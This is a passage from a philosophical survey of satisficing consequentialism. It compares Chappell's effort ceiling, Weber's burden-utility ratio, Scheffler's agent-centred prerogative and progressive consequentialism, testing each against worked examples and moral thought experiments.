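Turri's condition, that a good enough outcome must be at least as good as anything the agent could have achieved without an appreciable sacrifice, only partly settles how much sacrifice morality requires. Turri allows that morality may sometimes require an important sacrifice, and he finds it extremely dubious that it never does. He also thinks people are inclined to say that, beyond some level of sacrifice, morality requires nothing more.

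Suppose someone used the condition as the whole rule anyway. In the six-option example, if a loss of 2 is too small to matter but a loss of 5 is not, the best the agent can do without an appreciable sacrifice is small help, worth 60. Small help becomes the minimum, and every option with a better outcome also passes, including wasteful help. So the limit on sacrifice only sets a threshold on outcome value, and an agent who gives more than the minimum is still allowed to waste what they give.

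Slater argues against a rule of this form using a case from Joe Horton that shows how bad that can be. A building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by letting their own arms be crushed, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. But it seems wrong for a bystander who makes the sacrifice to save only one child. The rule permits this because saving one child is better than saving none.

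The obvious repair is to compare the sacrifices that the options require. If an agent may pass over a better option only when it would require a greater sacrifice from them, saving one child is wrong, and so is wasteful help. Bradley considered a self-sacrifice version of satisficing inspired by Garrett Cullity. Slater agrees with Bradley that this version avoids gratuitous loss but fails because it permits self-interested acts that are obviously wrong. If any extra sacrifice counts as an excuse, someone could let a stranger drown to keep their shoes dry, and a thief could take money because he would be poorer without it.

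A definite limit on required sacrifice deals with the shoes case, because the price of a pair of shoes falls below any sensible limit. It deals with the thief case only if a sacrifice means a loss from the agent's present position. If forgoing a gain also counts as a sacrifice, a large enough theft becomes permissible, because refraining from it would mean giving up more than the limit requires.

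It is also hard to say how high the limit should be. Slater cites Elizabeth Ashford's remark that morality may sometimes require a sacrifice as extreme as hacking off one's own leg with a blunt machete. A fixed limit would have to be high enough to allow for that sacrifice, so it would not help someone decide whether they may go to the cinema instead of giving the money away.

### Chappell's rule

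Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, combines a limit on burden with a ban on waste, but he measures burden as effort of will. He calls the most effort that morality can require of an agent in a situation the effort ceiling, X. His first version appeared in a blog post, *Satisficing by Effort* (2011). It required only that an act do at least as much good as anything the agent could do with up to X effort, so it permitted saving one child in Horton's case. The later rule also covers agents who go beyond the ceiling. It works in three steps:

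1. Find the ceiling X for this agent in this situation.
2. Find the best outcome that the agent could bring about with no more than X effort. The agent must do at least that much good.
3. If the agent chooses to use more effort than X, find the best outcome they could bring about with that greater effort. They must do at least that much good.

Let E(a) be the effort that option a takes. Then a is permissible if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every option b with E(b) no greater than the larger of X and E(a). If an easier option does more good than a harder one, the agent may not choose the harder one, so the rule does not require effort for its own sake.

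If the burdens in the six-option example are units of effort, the rule gives these results:

| Ceiling X | Least good the agent must do | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Do nothing, small help, efficient help, great sacrifice |
| 2 | 60 | Small help, efficient help, great sacrifice |
| 5 | 90 | Efficient help, great sacrifice |
| 20 | 100 | Great sacrifice |

A ceiling on required effort never permits interfering or wasteful help, wherever it is set. With a ceiling of 2, an agent may give small help, worth 60, but not wasteful help, worth 70, because efficient help would take the same effort as wasteful help and do more good. No threshold on outcome value could permit the option worth 60 and forbid the one worth 70, because all such thresholds obey Vallentyne's principle of value promotion.

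This has a drawback. Suppose an agent is attached to a wasteful charity and will not support the efficient one. Under the rule, they act wrongly if they give to the wasteful charity, but they could avoid acting wrongly by giving small help instead, which would leave the world 10 units worse.

The rule uses only two rankings, one of outcomes by value and one of options by effort. Once X is fixed, the verdicts on the original options stay the same despite good news elsewhere in the world, a terrible extra option or a second way of making the same donation. These changes caused problems for the comparative thresholds. But the rankings leave out the size of the differences, so a trivial improvement counts the same as an enormous one.

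Chappell's account of supererogation is also more natural than the one implied by a threshold on outcome value. Such a threshold may count staying in a chair as going beyond duty if it happens to do a great deal of good. Under Chappell's rule, an act that takes no effort is never supererogatory, and it is required if it is the best option.

Finding the best option can itself be hard work. A reader of *Satisficing by Effort* imagined two easy acts, one with much better consequences than the other, where finding out which is better would take a huge effort. The rule forbids the worse act, but blaming someone who guesses wrong seems too demanding. Chappell replied that the rule concerns what is permissible given the facts. A rule for what is permissible given the agent's evidence would use expected value instead. The two acts would then be equally good, and the agent would have to do the research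 only if the effort it took was under the ceiling.

### Why effort and not cost

Chappell compares two cases in which a person could save many lives by giving up part of their savings. In the first, they would have to make the donation, and they have never seriously considered doing anything like that. In the second, they have set up the same payment while sleepwalking, dreamed about it, and woken up somewhat used to the idea. Letting the payment go through costs as much as making it would have, but it is much less demanding. Chappell does not think the difference between acting and refraining matters in itself. If someone found it as hard to leave the payment alone as to make it, both would be equally demanding.

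In Chappell's next example, an action takes effort but does not make the person worse off. A lazy person may know that they will feel better as soon as they start exercising, and still find it hard to go to the gym. Exercise is good for them, so the burden must lie in getting themselves there, not in the physical effort of lifting weights. Measuring burdens by this kind of effort also lets Chappell answer Sobel, who asked why nobody complains that ordinary morality is too demanding on the poor. It may leave them much worse off, but it does not require them to do anything difficult.

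These examples show that effort can be a burden even when an act requires no sacrifice, but sacrifice may matter too. We can test this with a case where the effort is low and the sacrifice is severe. In Chappell's example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. He can save either his best friend or five strangers, and he would find it easy to save the strangers. He also knows that, once the pill wears off, his friend's death will devastate him for the rest of his life. Chappell accepts that Adam must save the strangers if that is the best outcome, and suspects that people who disagree doubt that it is. But someone could agree that it is the best outcome and still think that a lifetime of grief is too much to require.

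Another reader of the 2011 post found a problem in the opposite direction. Suppose the rule requires at most 100 units of effort. One act takes 100 units of effort and produces 50 units of welfare for the agent and 1,000 for others. A second act takes 101 units of effort and produces 51 and 1,001. The rule permits the first act, even though the second is better for everyone, including the agent. A rule that limited the sacrifice of welfare instead of effort would not excuse the agent, because choosing the second act over the first involves no such sacrifice.

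Chappell mentions a hybrid view that would give weight to both effort and sacrifice, and says that most of his argument could be adapted to it. He prefers to count effort alone, partly because a hybrid would need a rule for balancing the two. That would complicate the view, but it is a weak reason to leave out sacrifice, which also matters.

### Whether a limit makes morality less demanding

Case questions an assumption behind all these proposals, that a theory becomes less demanding when it requires less. He suggests that a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. His analogy is an onerous law that everyone agrees is useless and nobody enforces. The law requires a great deal, but it seems odd to worry about how demanding it is when it has no force. Conversely, a theory could no longer count it as wrong to keep one's money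 and still imply that people have decisive reason to give it away. On Case's account, that theory would be as demanding as before.

The argument applies directly to Chappell, whose *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* recommends satisficing as an account of obligation and maximizing as an account of what people have most reason to do. So even when the great sacrifice far exceeds the ceiling, an agent who gives efficient help and stops there makes a kind of mistake, though not a blameworthy one.

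Case finds it unclear that a theory is less demanding because it frees people from blame, though a defender of ceilings might reply that this is the relief people wanted. He imagines two theories that agree about how strong Sam's reasons are for doing something and disagree only about whether blame would be fitting if he didn't do it. If blame is a burden that Sam has reason to avoid, the theories no longer agree about his reasons. If it isn't, their disagreement hardly seems to matter.

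This goes too far. A doctor who tells a patient that they have most reason to take up running has not demanded that they do it, and a patient who stays at home has not wronged the doctor. Falling short of the best choice is different from being answerable to other people. But Case's argument does show that the relief is modest, since Chappell's version of the theory won't reassure someone who hoped to hear that they had good reason to keep their money.

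### Selfish people and personal projects

An effort ceiling seems to favour bad people, because a selfish person who finds it exhausting to help anyone will reach it after doing very little. Chappell avoids this by letting the ceiling vary from person to person. He sets it at the effort a particular agent would need in order to make up for their shortcomings and act with adequate concern for others, a standard he takes from theories of blame. A selfish person therefore has a high ceiling. If they become more caring, so that decent behaviour takes a quarter of the effort it used to, their ceiling also falls to a quarter, though what they have to do for others may stay the same.

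Chappell treats malice the same way. Someone who longs to ruin things for others must make whatever effort it takes to restrain themselves, because no decent person wants to harm people for its own sake. A reader of the 2011 post worried that people could also lower their obligations by corrupting their own characters. Chappell replied that doing so would be very wrong, and that acting permissibly isn't what a consequentialist should ultimately aim at.

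Chappell considers personal projects a more serious problem. Training for a marathon and practising an instrument both take willpower. If a training run takes 5 units of effort and helping others efficiently also takes 5, the runner could have done more good without trying any harder. The run is therefore wrong under the rule, for the same reason that wasteful help is.

Chappell offers a partial reply, which he calls promising but not decisive. Skipping one run may be easy, but a lifelong policy of putting effort only into morality would be very hard to keep up. Even people who don't think of their choices as a policy may find the constant restriction increasingly tiring. If someone could just as easily put all their effort into moral ends, Chappell thinks they should, because other people's lives matter more than hobbies.

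The difficulty is that the rule judges this morning's run rather than the whole policy. The runner may be able to skip today's run without much strain, and the same will be true tomorrow. To protect the marathon, Chappell would have to count some of the policy's strain towards each choice, and he doesn't explain how.

### The second-best charity

In 2020, Slater objected that the ban on waste is too strict. In one of his cases, someone takes their mother out to dinner, although it would have been permissible to do nothing. They choose their own favourite restaurant instead of hers, which makes the two of them slightly less happy in total. If both outings take the same effort, this choice is wrong under the rule. Slater later added a case in which someone walks to a vending machine and buys lemonade when cola would have made them happier. Nobody else is affected, but the choice is still morally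 wrong under Chappell's rule.

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, gives a more serious example based on Slater's objection. A person decides to give all their savings to charity, which is far more than morality requires. They can choose a charity that fights hunger or one that does slightly less good but funds research into an illness that their mother spent her career trying to cure. Most people would not condemn the donor for choosing the research.

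Under Chappell's rule, whether the donor acts wrongly depends on how finely we measure burdens. If slight preferences don't count, the two donations are equally burdensome and the donor must choose the hunger charity. If they do count, giving to the hunger charity is a little harder, so the donor is allowed to choose the research. But then someone who runs into a burning building is also allowed to save two people and leave a third whom they dislike, because saving all three would be slightly harder.

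Slater concedes that a defender of the rule could accept the strict verdicts and say that the wrongs are minor. That reply is plausible for the restaurant but harder to accept for the donor, because under the rule the donor would have done nothing wrong by giving far less to the better charity, or perhaps nothing. The donor's case differs from the rescuer's in the amount of good at stake, which is slight for the donor and a whole life for the rescuer. A rule that only ranks outcomes cannot take account of that difference.

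### A slightly harder rescue

Slater later objects that the ban on waste is also too weak. He changes Horton's case so that saving both children is very slightly harder than saving one. For instance, the second child has a cold that the bystander would rather not catch. The bystander will lose both arms either way, but the rule permits saving only one child because that takes less effort.

Slater gives a general method for constructing such cases. Doing nothing is permissible. A second option takes 5 units of effort and produces 10 units of good, while a third takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000. Chappell's rule permits all three, even if the second option involves a murder that the third would avoid. In Weber's version, the agent has a leg caught in a bear trap and must lose it to stop a runaway trolley. They can then hobble to a nearby bridge and push a man onto the track, or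 go slightly further and push a sandbag instead.

Chappell anticipated the general problem and wrote that the ceiling should vary with the context, so that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. But no choice of X gives the right answer in the changed version of Horton's case. Doing nothing is permissible only if X is lower than the effort of saving one child. With X that low, the rule also permits saving only one child, because no better option takes as little effort. If X is high enough to cover saving both children, the bystander is no longer free to do nothing and must give up both arms.

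Slater therefore tries changing the rule itself. One revision requires anyone who goes beyond the ceiling to do as much good as possible within the same rough band of effort. This solves the problem with the cold but creates another at the edges of the bands. Suppose that giving anything from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard, while giving £100 feels harder. Suppose also that £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and each extra penny does a tiny amount of good. Under the revised rule, a person who would have given £50 must give £99 but may stop there, a pound short of saving the second child. If they must apply the rule again at £99, they have to move up to £100 and then keep going for as long as a little more effort does a little more good, which brings back the extreme demands that the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

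Another revision forbids passing over an option that takes similar effort and does significantly more good. This allows the donor to support the research and requires the bystander to save both children. But "significantly" is hard to define. If it means a large proportion of the good at stake, killing one person becomes insignificant when there are a thousand passengers on the trolley. If one life is always significant, a donor who has already given generously must keep giving a few dollars more whenever that would save another life, while a person who did the bare minimum has no such duty.

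Slater thinks dividing the extra good by the extra effort is more promising, but objects that this fails for people with unusual motives. In his example, an agent can reach either a gun or a sandbag, and will lose her legs whichever way she goes. She hates Bob so much that she would find it easy to go and shoot him but extremely hard to go to the sandbag. Because the better option takes so much more effort, the rule may permit the murder.

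Chappell's treatment of malice doesn't solve this. The agent can restrain her hatred by staying where she is, but then all the passengers die, so shooting Bob still has the better outcome. The rule would forbid the shooting only if the ceiling were high enough to include going to the sandbag. It would then require her to lose her legs, although someone without her hatred would be allowed to stay put.

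Slater also considers measuring the effort that a typical person would need. A typical person does not want to shoot Bob, so the agent's hatred would no longer excuse her. But effort was meant to count because moral demands weigh on the will of the person who has to meet them. A measure based on typical people would leave out the extra effort caused by a phobia as well as the extra effort caused by hatred.

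Chappell offers a different reply to Mulgan's earlier cases of killing. A killer is usually vividly aware of the victim, whereas people who don't give to charity are hardly aware of the strangers who die as a result. Ignoring a need right in front of you shows less concern for others, so killing is more often blameworthy than letting someone die. This supports the common view that the agent in the bear trap would be wrong to push the man, but the rule with its single ceiling still permits pushing him. Chappell would have to judge the concern shown by each option directly, instead of using one ceiling for the whole choice.

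### How much is at stake

Weber argues that the idea of a ceiling is mistaken, because whether a burden is too much to ask depends on what it achieves. In one of Weber's examples, someone has a spare bouquet of flowers that an elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and the person is comfortable in their chair. Chappell's rule requires the person to take the flowers round, because the effort is well below any plausible ceiling. Weber thinks the neighbour would have no grounds for resentment if the person stayed at home. The rule can also require a much heavier burden, just below the ceiling, for a tiny improvement.

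In another example, a person is stuck on a railway track in front of a crowded express train. They can save themselves only by blowing up the train, which would kill most of the passengers. Weber says that Chappell's rule permits the explosion because doing nothing and dying would take an immense effort of will. Chappell could reply that anyone with adequate concern for the passengers would make that effort, so the ceiling must be higher here. But that would raise the ceiling because so many lives are at stake, and the same reasoning would lower it for the flowers.

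## A minimum return of good for each added burden

Weber's alternative to a ceiling is to compare each extra burden directly with the extra good it brings. Under this rule, an option is permissible if it passes two tests:

1. No equally or less burdensome option has a better outcome.
2. No more burdensome option has an outcome that is better by enough to justify the extra burden.

The first test bans gratuitous loss. The second depends on what Weber calls the burden-utility ratio. If option a is both better and more burdensome than option b, the ratio is:

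(V(a) − V(b)) ÷ (burden of a − burden of b)

The agent is not permitted to choose b if this ratio reaches a required level, r. Weber's rule is meant to work whether burden means lost welfare or effort of will. Weber doesn't propose a value for r.

If r is zero, any improvement justifies any burden, and the rule is the same as maximizing. If r is extremely high, only the first test matters, and the rule gives the same results as Chappell's with a ceiling of zero. The best option always passes both tests because nothing is better than it.

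In the six-option example, interfering and wasteful help fail the first test whatever r is. The second test compares the other four options:

| Change of option | Extra good | Extra burden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing to small help | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Do nothing to efficient help | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Do nothing to great sacrifice | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Small help to efficient help | 30 | 3 | 10 |
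| Small help to great sacrifice | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Efficient help to great sacrifice | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |

A required ratio of 5 rules out doing nothing and small help but permits efficient help and the great sacrifice. A ratio of 12 permits all four options, and a ratio of 0.5 permits only the great sacrifice. Any ratio from 1 to 10 gives the same result as 5, so a rough idea of the right number is enough for this choice.

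Additional good elsewhere in the world doesn't affect these verdicts, because the rule uses only differences in value. But they change with the stakes. If every outcome value were ten times as large, moving from efficient help to the great sacrifice would have a ratio of 6.7, so a required ratio of 5 would make the sacrifice obligatory. Chappell's rule, with its ceiling held fixed, would give the same verdict as before.

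### Burdens without a ceiling

According to Weber, anyone who sets an absolute ceiling claims both that an agent can never object to a burden below it as too demanding and that morality can never require a burden above it. Weber uses the bouquet of flowers against the first claim, since the ratio of good to burden in taking the flowers round is plausibly too low to make it obligatory. The express train is used against the second, since the ratio for sparing the train is high enough.

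York's *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* (2024) draws a related distinction between two kinds of demandingness objection. One kind considers only the size of the burden. In the other, which York calls reasons-based, the acceptable burden depends on the reasons for bearing it. York's example is a theory that requires someone to donate their eyes to a person who would get more utility from them. Weber's rule would make this donation optional if the recipient gained only slightly more than the donor lost, because the net gain would be small compared with the burden.

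A defender of ceilings could say that keeping the flowers is wrong, but only very slightly. Weber replies that moral blame is serious by nature, so it makes little sense to speak of very slight blame. People also treat small favours and kind gestures as going beyond duty, and the neighbour would have reason to be grateful for the flowers.

This reply fits badly with the first test. If taking the flowers round were no burden, Weber's rule would make it wrong to keep them, although the neighbour would miss out on the same small pleasure. So the loss being trivial cannot be what makes staying at home permissible. Weber disagrees with readers who want to permit trivial losses even when the burdens are equal, but says that they can replace the first test.

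The train is a stronger case than Weber's second example, which causes trouble for the rule. Two people need the same life-saving drug, and one of them has it. Common-sense morality forbids the other to kill for it, which Weber takes as further evidence that there is no ceiling. But if the two lives are equally valuable and killing has no other bad effects, refraining doesn't make the outcome any better, so the ratio is zero and Weber's rule permits the killing.

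The rule solves the problem of the slightly harder rescue, which no ceiling could. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, saving one child is worth 100 and saving both is worth 200. Losing both arms is a burden of 50, and catching the second child's cold adds 1. If the required ratio is 5, the bystander may do nothing, because the ratio is 2 for saving one child and about 3.9 for saving both. But saving the second child as well adds 100 units of good for 1 unit of burden, so a bystander who gives up their arms must save both.

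The donor who prefers medical research to a slightly better hunger charity is also in a better position. If giving to the hunger charity would do 20 more units of good but be 5 units harder for this donor, the ratio is 4 and the donor may support the research. If it would be only 1 unit harder, the ratio is 20 and the donor is not permitted to support the research. So Weber's rule gives donors some freedom to follow their attachments, and more when those attachments are stronger.

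### When donations add up

The rule can still require enormous sacrifices. Weber considers a series of donations in which each €50 saves one life. If the first €50 is worth giving, and each later €50 is no more burdensome, the donor must keep giving until the money runs out.

Weber adapted this series from Ulla Wessels (2015), in *Beyond the Call of Duty*, who describes a donor with five options:

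| Donation | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| €0 | 0 |
| €50 | 1 |
| €5,000 | 100 |
| €10,000 | 101 |
| €10,050 | 200 |

Wessels stipulates that the donor must give at least €50 and that €5,000 is more than duty requires. She also assumes that another €50 makes little difference to someone giving such large sums. Giving exactly €10,000 is then wrong, because another €50 would save 99 more people. Yet giving €10,000 saves one more person than giving €5,000, which is supererogatory. Wessels calls this a supererogation hole, a wrong option that is better than a supererogatory one. Wasteful help is also a supererogation hole when the required ratio is 12, because small help is then supererogatory.

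Weber's rule also forbids giving exactly €10,000, but it does not easily yield the €50 minimum. Raising the donation from €50 to €5,000 saves 99 more people for €4,950, which is again one life for every €50. If the burden is proportional to the money, a constant required ratio of good to burden that makes the first €50 obligatory also makes the full €5,000 obligatory. To keep the minimum at €50, the later euros would have to count as a greater burden than the first ones.

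Wessels changes the case so that, beyond €10,050, each additional €50 saves another 100 people. Someone willing to give €10,000 would then have to give €50,000 if they had it, because each extra €50 would do so much good. She rejects the simplest solution, a fixed limit on what anyone must bear. However much a person has already given, we can imagine a case where one more moment of pain would prevent many deaths, and she thinks morality could require the person to bear it.

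She instead proposes a *bulk discount*, which reduces the sacrifice required for the same good as the agent becomes worse off or does more. For example, a donor already giving €10,000 might have to add €50, while one already giving €11,000 might have to add only €25. Obligations can still grow without limit, but more slowly.

Weber shows how to build this into the ratio by replacing each burden x with cˣ, where c is a number greater than 1. Suppose c is 2, each donation adds 1 to the burden, and each life saved is worth 100. The adjusted burden of successive donations is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the ratio falls from 100 for the first donation to 6.25 for the fifth and about 3.1 for the sixth. With a required ratio of 5, the donor may stop after five donations, which total €250. If the sixth donation saved two people instead of one, its ratio would be 6.25 and the donor would have to make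 it too.

Weber doesn't think this adjustment is necessary, because money is worth more to people when they have less of it. Someone who has already given away a great deal loses more welfare by giving another €50, so even a constant ratio eventually lets them stop. Weber makes a similar argument about effort. After twenty hours of strenuous work, another hour may take more willpower than the first, which already makes it a greater burden. If it doesn't, Weber sees no reason to treat it differently.

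This makes the rule less harsh, but possibly not by much. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that halving someone's wealth always reduces their welfare by the same amount. A donor starts with €50,000, and each €50 they give saves a life, which does a hundred times the good needed to justify giving the first €50. They would have to keep giving until they had about €500 left. A much higher required ratio would let them stop sooner, but it would also excuse people from helping in other cases.

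Weber's argument also leaves out part of Wessels's reason for a discount. Wessels wants to consider how much someone has already done, as well as how badly off they now are. A very rich donor who has given away a million euros may hardly notice giving another €50. Under Weber's rule, that donor has no more right to stop than someone equally rich who has given nothing.

### Scheffler's prerogative

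Weber acknowledges that the rule has the same structure as the agent-centred prerogative that Scheffler (1982) defended earlier in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. This prerogative permits people to give their own interests extra weight. They may always choose the best outcome, but they have to do so only when the alternatives are too much worse, given the sacrifice that the best outcome would require of them.

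Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), restates this with a multiplier, M. An agent may choose an option that is better for them and worse for others as long as the others lose no more than M times what the agent gains. Weber's ratio divides the gain to everyone, including the agent, by the burden, so if burden means lost welfare, a required ratio of r corresponds to a multiplier of about r + 1. For example, moving from efficient help to the great sacrifice lowers the agent's welfare by 15 and raises others' by 25. The ratio is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67, and the multiplier needed to excuse the agent from the sacrifice is 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.67.

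Scheffler and Weber justify their proposals differently. Scheffler starts from the idea that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial importance. Weber objects that this makes the demandingness complaint depend on rejecting the utilitarian view of value or of what people have most reason to do. Weber wants to keep both views and change only what counts as morally wrong. The contrast over value seems overstated, because Scheffler keeps an impartial ranking of outcomes and uses the extra weight only to decide what an agent may do. But Weber's version is more flexible about burdens, since Scheffler has to measure them as losses of welfare.

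Kagan argues that such a prerogative permits people to harm others for their own gain. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But a multiplier large enough to permit someone to keep the money also seems to permit them to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In both cases someone dies so that the agent can have the money, and under the prerogative, only the size of others' loss matters, not who causes it.

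The same objection applies to Weber's rule. If everyone's life is worth the same and the burden of dying is the loss of one life, a required ratio of 5 means an agent must die to save six people but need not die to save five. It also means an agent may kill five people to save their own life. Dying instead would save a net four lives for the burden of one, a ratio of only 4. Raising the required ratio to spare donors would increase the number of people an agent may kill.

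In an essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replies that Kagan's two cases are less alike than they seem. People usually mind losing money more than failing to gain it. A murderer also risks prison, self-disgust and the loss of people who love them, so $10,000 gained by murder is unlikely to benefit them as much as $10,000 they already own. In general, refraining from killing requires far less sacrifice than preventing deaths. Someone gives up very little by not posting poisoned food to people in a distant country, but could have to give up most of what they have to save people there from starvation.

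These differences reduce the number of killings that the prerogative permits, but Scheffler recognizes that they may not rule out all of them. Someone who could kill without remorse would have less to lose, so the prerogative might permit him to kill when it forbids others. Scheffler answers that lacking remorse doesn't remove every penalty or show that killing is good for the killer. He adds that a world where people routinely killed for profit would be much worse than one where they routinely kept their money. But he admits that the prerogative applies to one act at a time, and a single murder does not have the consequences of a general practice.

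Scheffler therefore considers a *no-harm* version of the prerogative. It lets people favour their own interests, but forbids them to harm anyone unless doing so produces the best available outcome. Under this version, an agent may not kill the uncle for his money but may keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger.

### Jack's envelope and the woman who hates Bob

A similar problem arises in one of Bradley's cases, where Jack can keep an envelope of money, though this makes other people worse off. Suppose keeping it makes Jack 20 units better off but leaves the world 80 units worse. Giving it up would then do 4 units of good for each unit of burden on Jack (80 ÷ 20). If the required ratio is higher than 4, Weber's rule permits Jack to keep the money.

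A required ratio of 3 would forbid this without changing any verdict in the six-option example. But it would still permit a theft that made Jack 20 units better off and the world 50 units worse. Any required ratio above zero permits some thefts like this, and a ratio of zero turns the rule back into maximizing.

Weber doesn't discuss the envelope, but could reply that giving up the money is not a burden because Jack would be no worse off than before he took it. Both options would then be equally burdensome, and the first test would forbid him to keep the money. This reply also deals with the uncle's inheritance, but it fails when someone harms others to avoid losing what they already have, such as a debtor who kills a creditor to avoid repaying $10,000. Repaying the money would leave the debtor worse off than before, so a high enough required ratio would permit the murder.

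Slater's case of the agent who hates Bob, and who will lose her legs on either route, raises the same problem when burden means effort. We can put numbers on her three options:

| Option | Outcome value | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot Bob and save ten passengers | 900 | 250 |
| Use the sandbag and save ten passengers | 1,000 | 280 |

With a required ratio of 5, she may do nothing, because shooting Bob has a ratio of 3.6 and using the sandbag has a ratio of about 3.57. She may also shoot Bob, because moving from the gun to the sandbag adds 100 units of good and 30 units of burden, a ratio of only about 3.3. Hating him more gives her a stronger excuse, since if her hatred added 20 units or less to the burden of using the sandbag, that last ratio would be at least 5 and the shooting would be wrong.

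Slater considers two replies a defender could make. The first is that only the difficulty of an act matters, whatever its cause, and the second is that the case is too strange for our intuitions to be reliable. Slater finds the first very hard to accept. He answers the second by noting that philosophers treated Mulgan's examples of killing, which are equally far-fetched, as a good reason to abandon thresholds on outcome value. The only new element in Slater's case is an unusual psychology, and people ordinarily judge each other's conduct despite differences in what they find difficult.

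Weber doesn't answer the hatred case either. In a footnote, Weber quotes Slater's ratio proposal and objects only that it keeps an absolute threshold on burden, but the hatred case doesn't depend on that threshold. Measuring burdens as lost welfare would help if frustrated hatred reduced the agent's welfare only slightly, but it wouldn't answer Kagan's objection.

Scheffler's no-harm prerogative gives a better answer. He describes an agent whose options have the same structure: a harmless one with the worst outcome, a better one that harms someone, and a harmless one with the best outcome that demands an extreme sacrifice. The prerogative permits both harmless options and forbids the harmful one. In Slater's case, it lets the agent stay where she is or use the sandbag, but not shoot Bob. Scheffler thinks the same reasoning extends to theft, so it would also forbid Jack to keep money he had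 stolen.

Weber could add this restriction to the ratio rule without forbidding anyone to bring about the best outcome. But permissibility would then depend on whether the agent causes the harm, as well as on how good the outcomes are and how burdensome the options are. The restriction also would not protect Bob if there were no sandbag, because shooting him would then have the best outcome.

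## Leaving the world better than one found it

Weber's ratio depends on a number that Weber does not supply, and other philosophers likewise give no numbers for the levels, shares and ceilings they propose. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson and Elliot (2009) try to do without a number. On their view, a right act is one that improves the world, and nobody has to improve it as much as they can.

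Jamieson and Elliot call satisficing ad hoc because nobody can explain why it should require, say, 20 percent of the best rather than 19.9 percent. They think improvement, like the maximum, is a natural place to draw a line. Slater treats their view as one more way of deciding what is good enough, although they offer it as an alternative to satisficing. Slater's classification seems right because the rule still compares an option's outcome value with a threshold. The threshold is now a baseline, the state of the world against which we measure the improvement. Facts about the world fix the baseline, so nobody has to pick a figure, but someone still has to choose which facts to use. Jamieson and Elliot consider four possibilities.

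The idea comes from environmental philosophy. Elliot first suggested it in *Faking Nature* (1997), a book about ecological restoration, where a central question is whether a restored area is worth less than it was before the damage. Jamieson and Elliot point out that people often think of sustainability as preserving resources or welfare, not maximizing them. They also mention John Locke's condition that anyone who takes resources from nature must leave as much and as good for others. These two ideas are weaker than the progressive rule because they require only that people not make things worse, a standard that someone who does nothing usually meets. The duty to help others comes entirely from the requirement to do better than the baseline rather than match it.

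### The efficiency requirement

If improving the world were enough to make an act right, it would be permissible to do less good for no reason. When two acts both improve the world and take the same effort, for example, both would be right even if one did slightly more good. Jamieson and Elliot therefore add that an act is right only if no alternative requiring the same effort would increase value more. The better act is no more demanding, they argue, so the aim of limiting demands doesn't justify permitting the worse one.

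Taken literally, their wording would permit a wasteful act that took slightly more effort than the efficient one, since the two would no longer take the same effort. It is better to compare each option with every option that takes equal or less effort. Let b be the value of the baseline and E(a) the effort that option a takes. Option a is then permissible if it meets two conditions:

1. V(a) > b.
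2. No option c with E(c) ≤ E(a) has V(c) > V(a).

The second condition is the same as Weber's first test, and Jamieson and Elliot published their version a decade before Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing*. In the six-option example, with the burdens read as effort, it always excludes interfering and wasteful help. The first condition depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Options that improve on it | Options that are also efficient |
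|---|---|---|
| 10 | All six | Do nothing, small help, efficient help, great sacrifice |
| 40 | Small help, wasteful help, efficient help, great sacrifice | Small help, efficient help, great sacrifice |
| 90 | Great sacrifice | Great sacrifice |
| 110 | None | None |

So the choice of baseline can make the difference between requiring nothing of the agent and requiring everything.

### Four baselines

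People often say that you should leave the world better than you found it. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, a book with the same title as Jamieson and Elliot's article, Vorobej (2024) calls this the *progressive constraint* and considers it profoundly ambiguous. Vorobej aims to separate the constraint's possible meanings and explore what the most promising ones would require. One chapter is about a version concerned with character, and the last two are about the pond argument and the ethics of charitable giving.

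On the most literal reading of the constraint, the baseline is the value of the world when the agent acts. But the world may be about to get much better or much worse anyway. Suppose its value is 10 when the agent acts and will rise to 40 if they do nothing. All six options then improve on the world as found, even interfering, which raises its value only to 20. The efficiency requirement forbids interfering, but the agent may still do nothing and take credit for an improvement that other people or natural events caused.

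Now suppose the world stands at 110 and is about to fall to 40. The great sacrifice would prevent most of the loss, but it would leave the world at 100, which still does not count as an improvement. If the world had stood at 90, the agent would have had to make the great sacrifice. Jamieson and Elliot say that in a catastrophe an agent would have to move heaven and earth, if that were possible and necessary, to get the world back above its previous level. This standard has the same defect as a fixed level of value, because events the agent cannot affect determine how much the agent must do. In a footnote, Jamieson and Elliot suggest that Bentham and Mill may have overlooked the problem because they were generally optimistic about the future.

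Jamieson and Elliot also leave aside the question of when to measure the result. Cutting down a forest for timber may make people better off next year and worse off in thirty years. A complete rule would need a way to add up the values at different times.

A second baseline is the value the world would have if the agent did nothing. Sinnott-Armstrong uses this baseline to define progressive consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the example, the baseline is 40 whether the world is getting better or worse, so small help, efficient help and the great sacrifice all pass. Jamieson and Elliot find this result attractive, although they reject the baseline. They picture a person who adds a candle to a bright world and lights one in a dark world.

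They reject doing nothing as the baseline for two reasons. Consequentialists generally deny that the difference between acting and failing to act matters in itself, and this baseline gives that difference a central role. It can also be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. Someone holding a rope with a climber on the other end might do nothing by continuing to hold it or by letting their hands go slack. If doing nothing means letting go, merely holding on counts as improving the world, but if it means holding on, the person has to do some further good to improve it.

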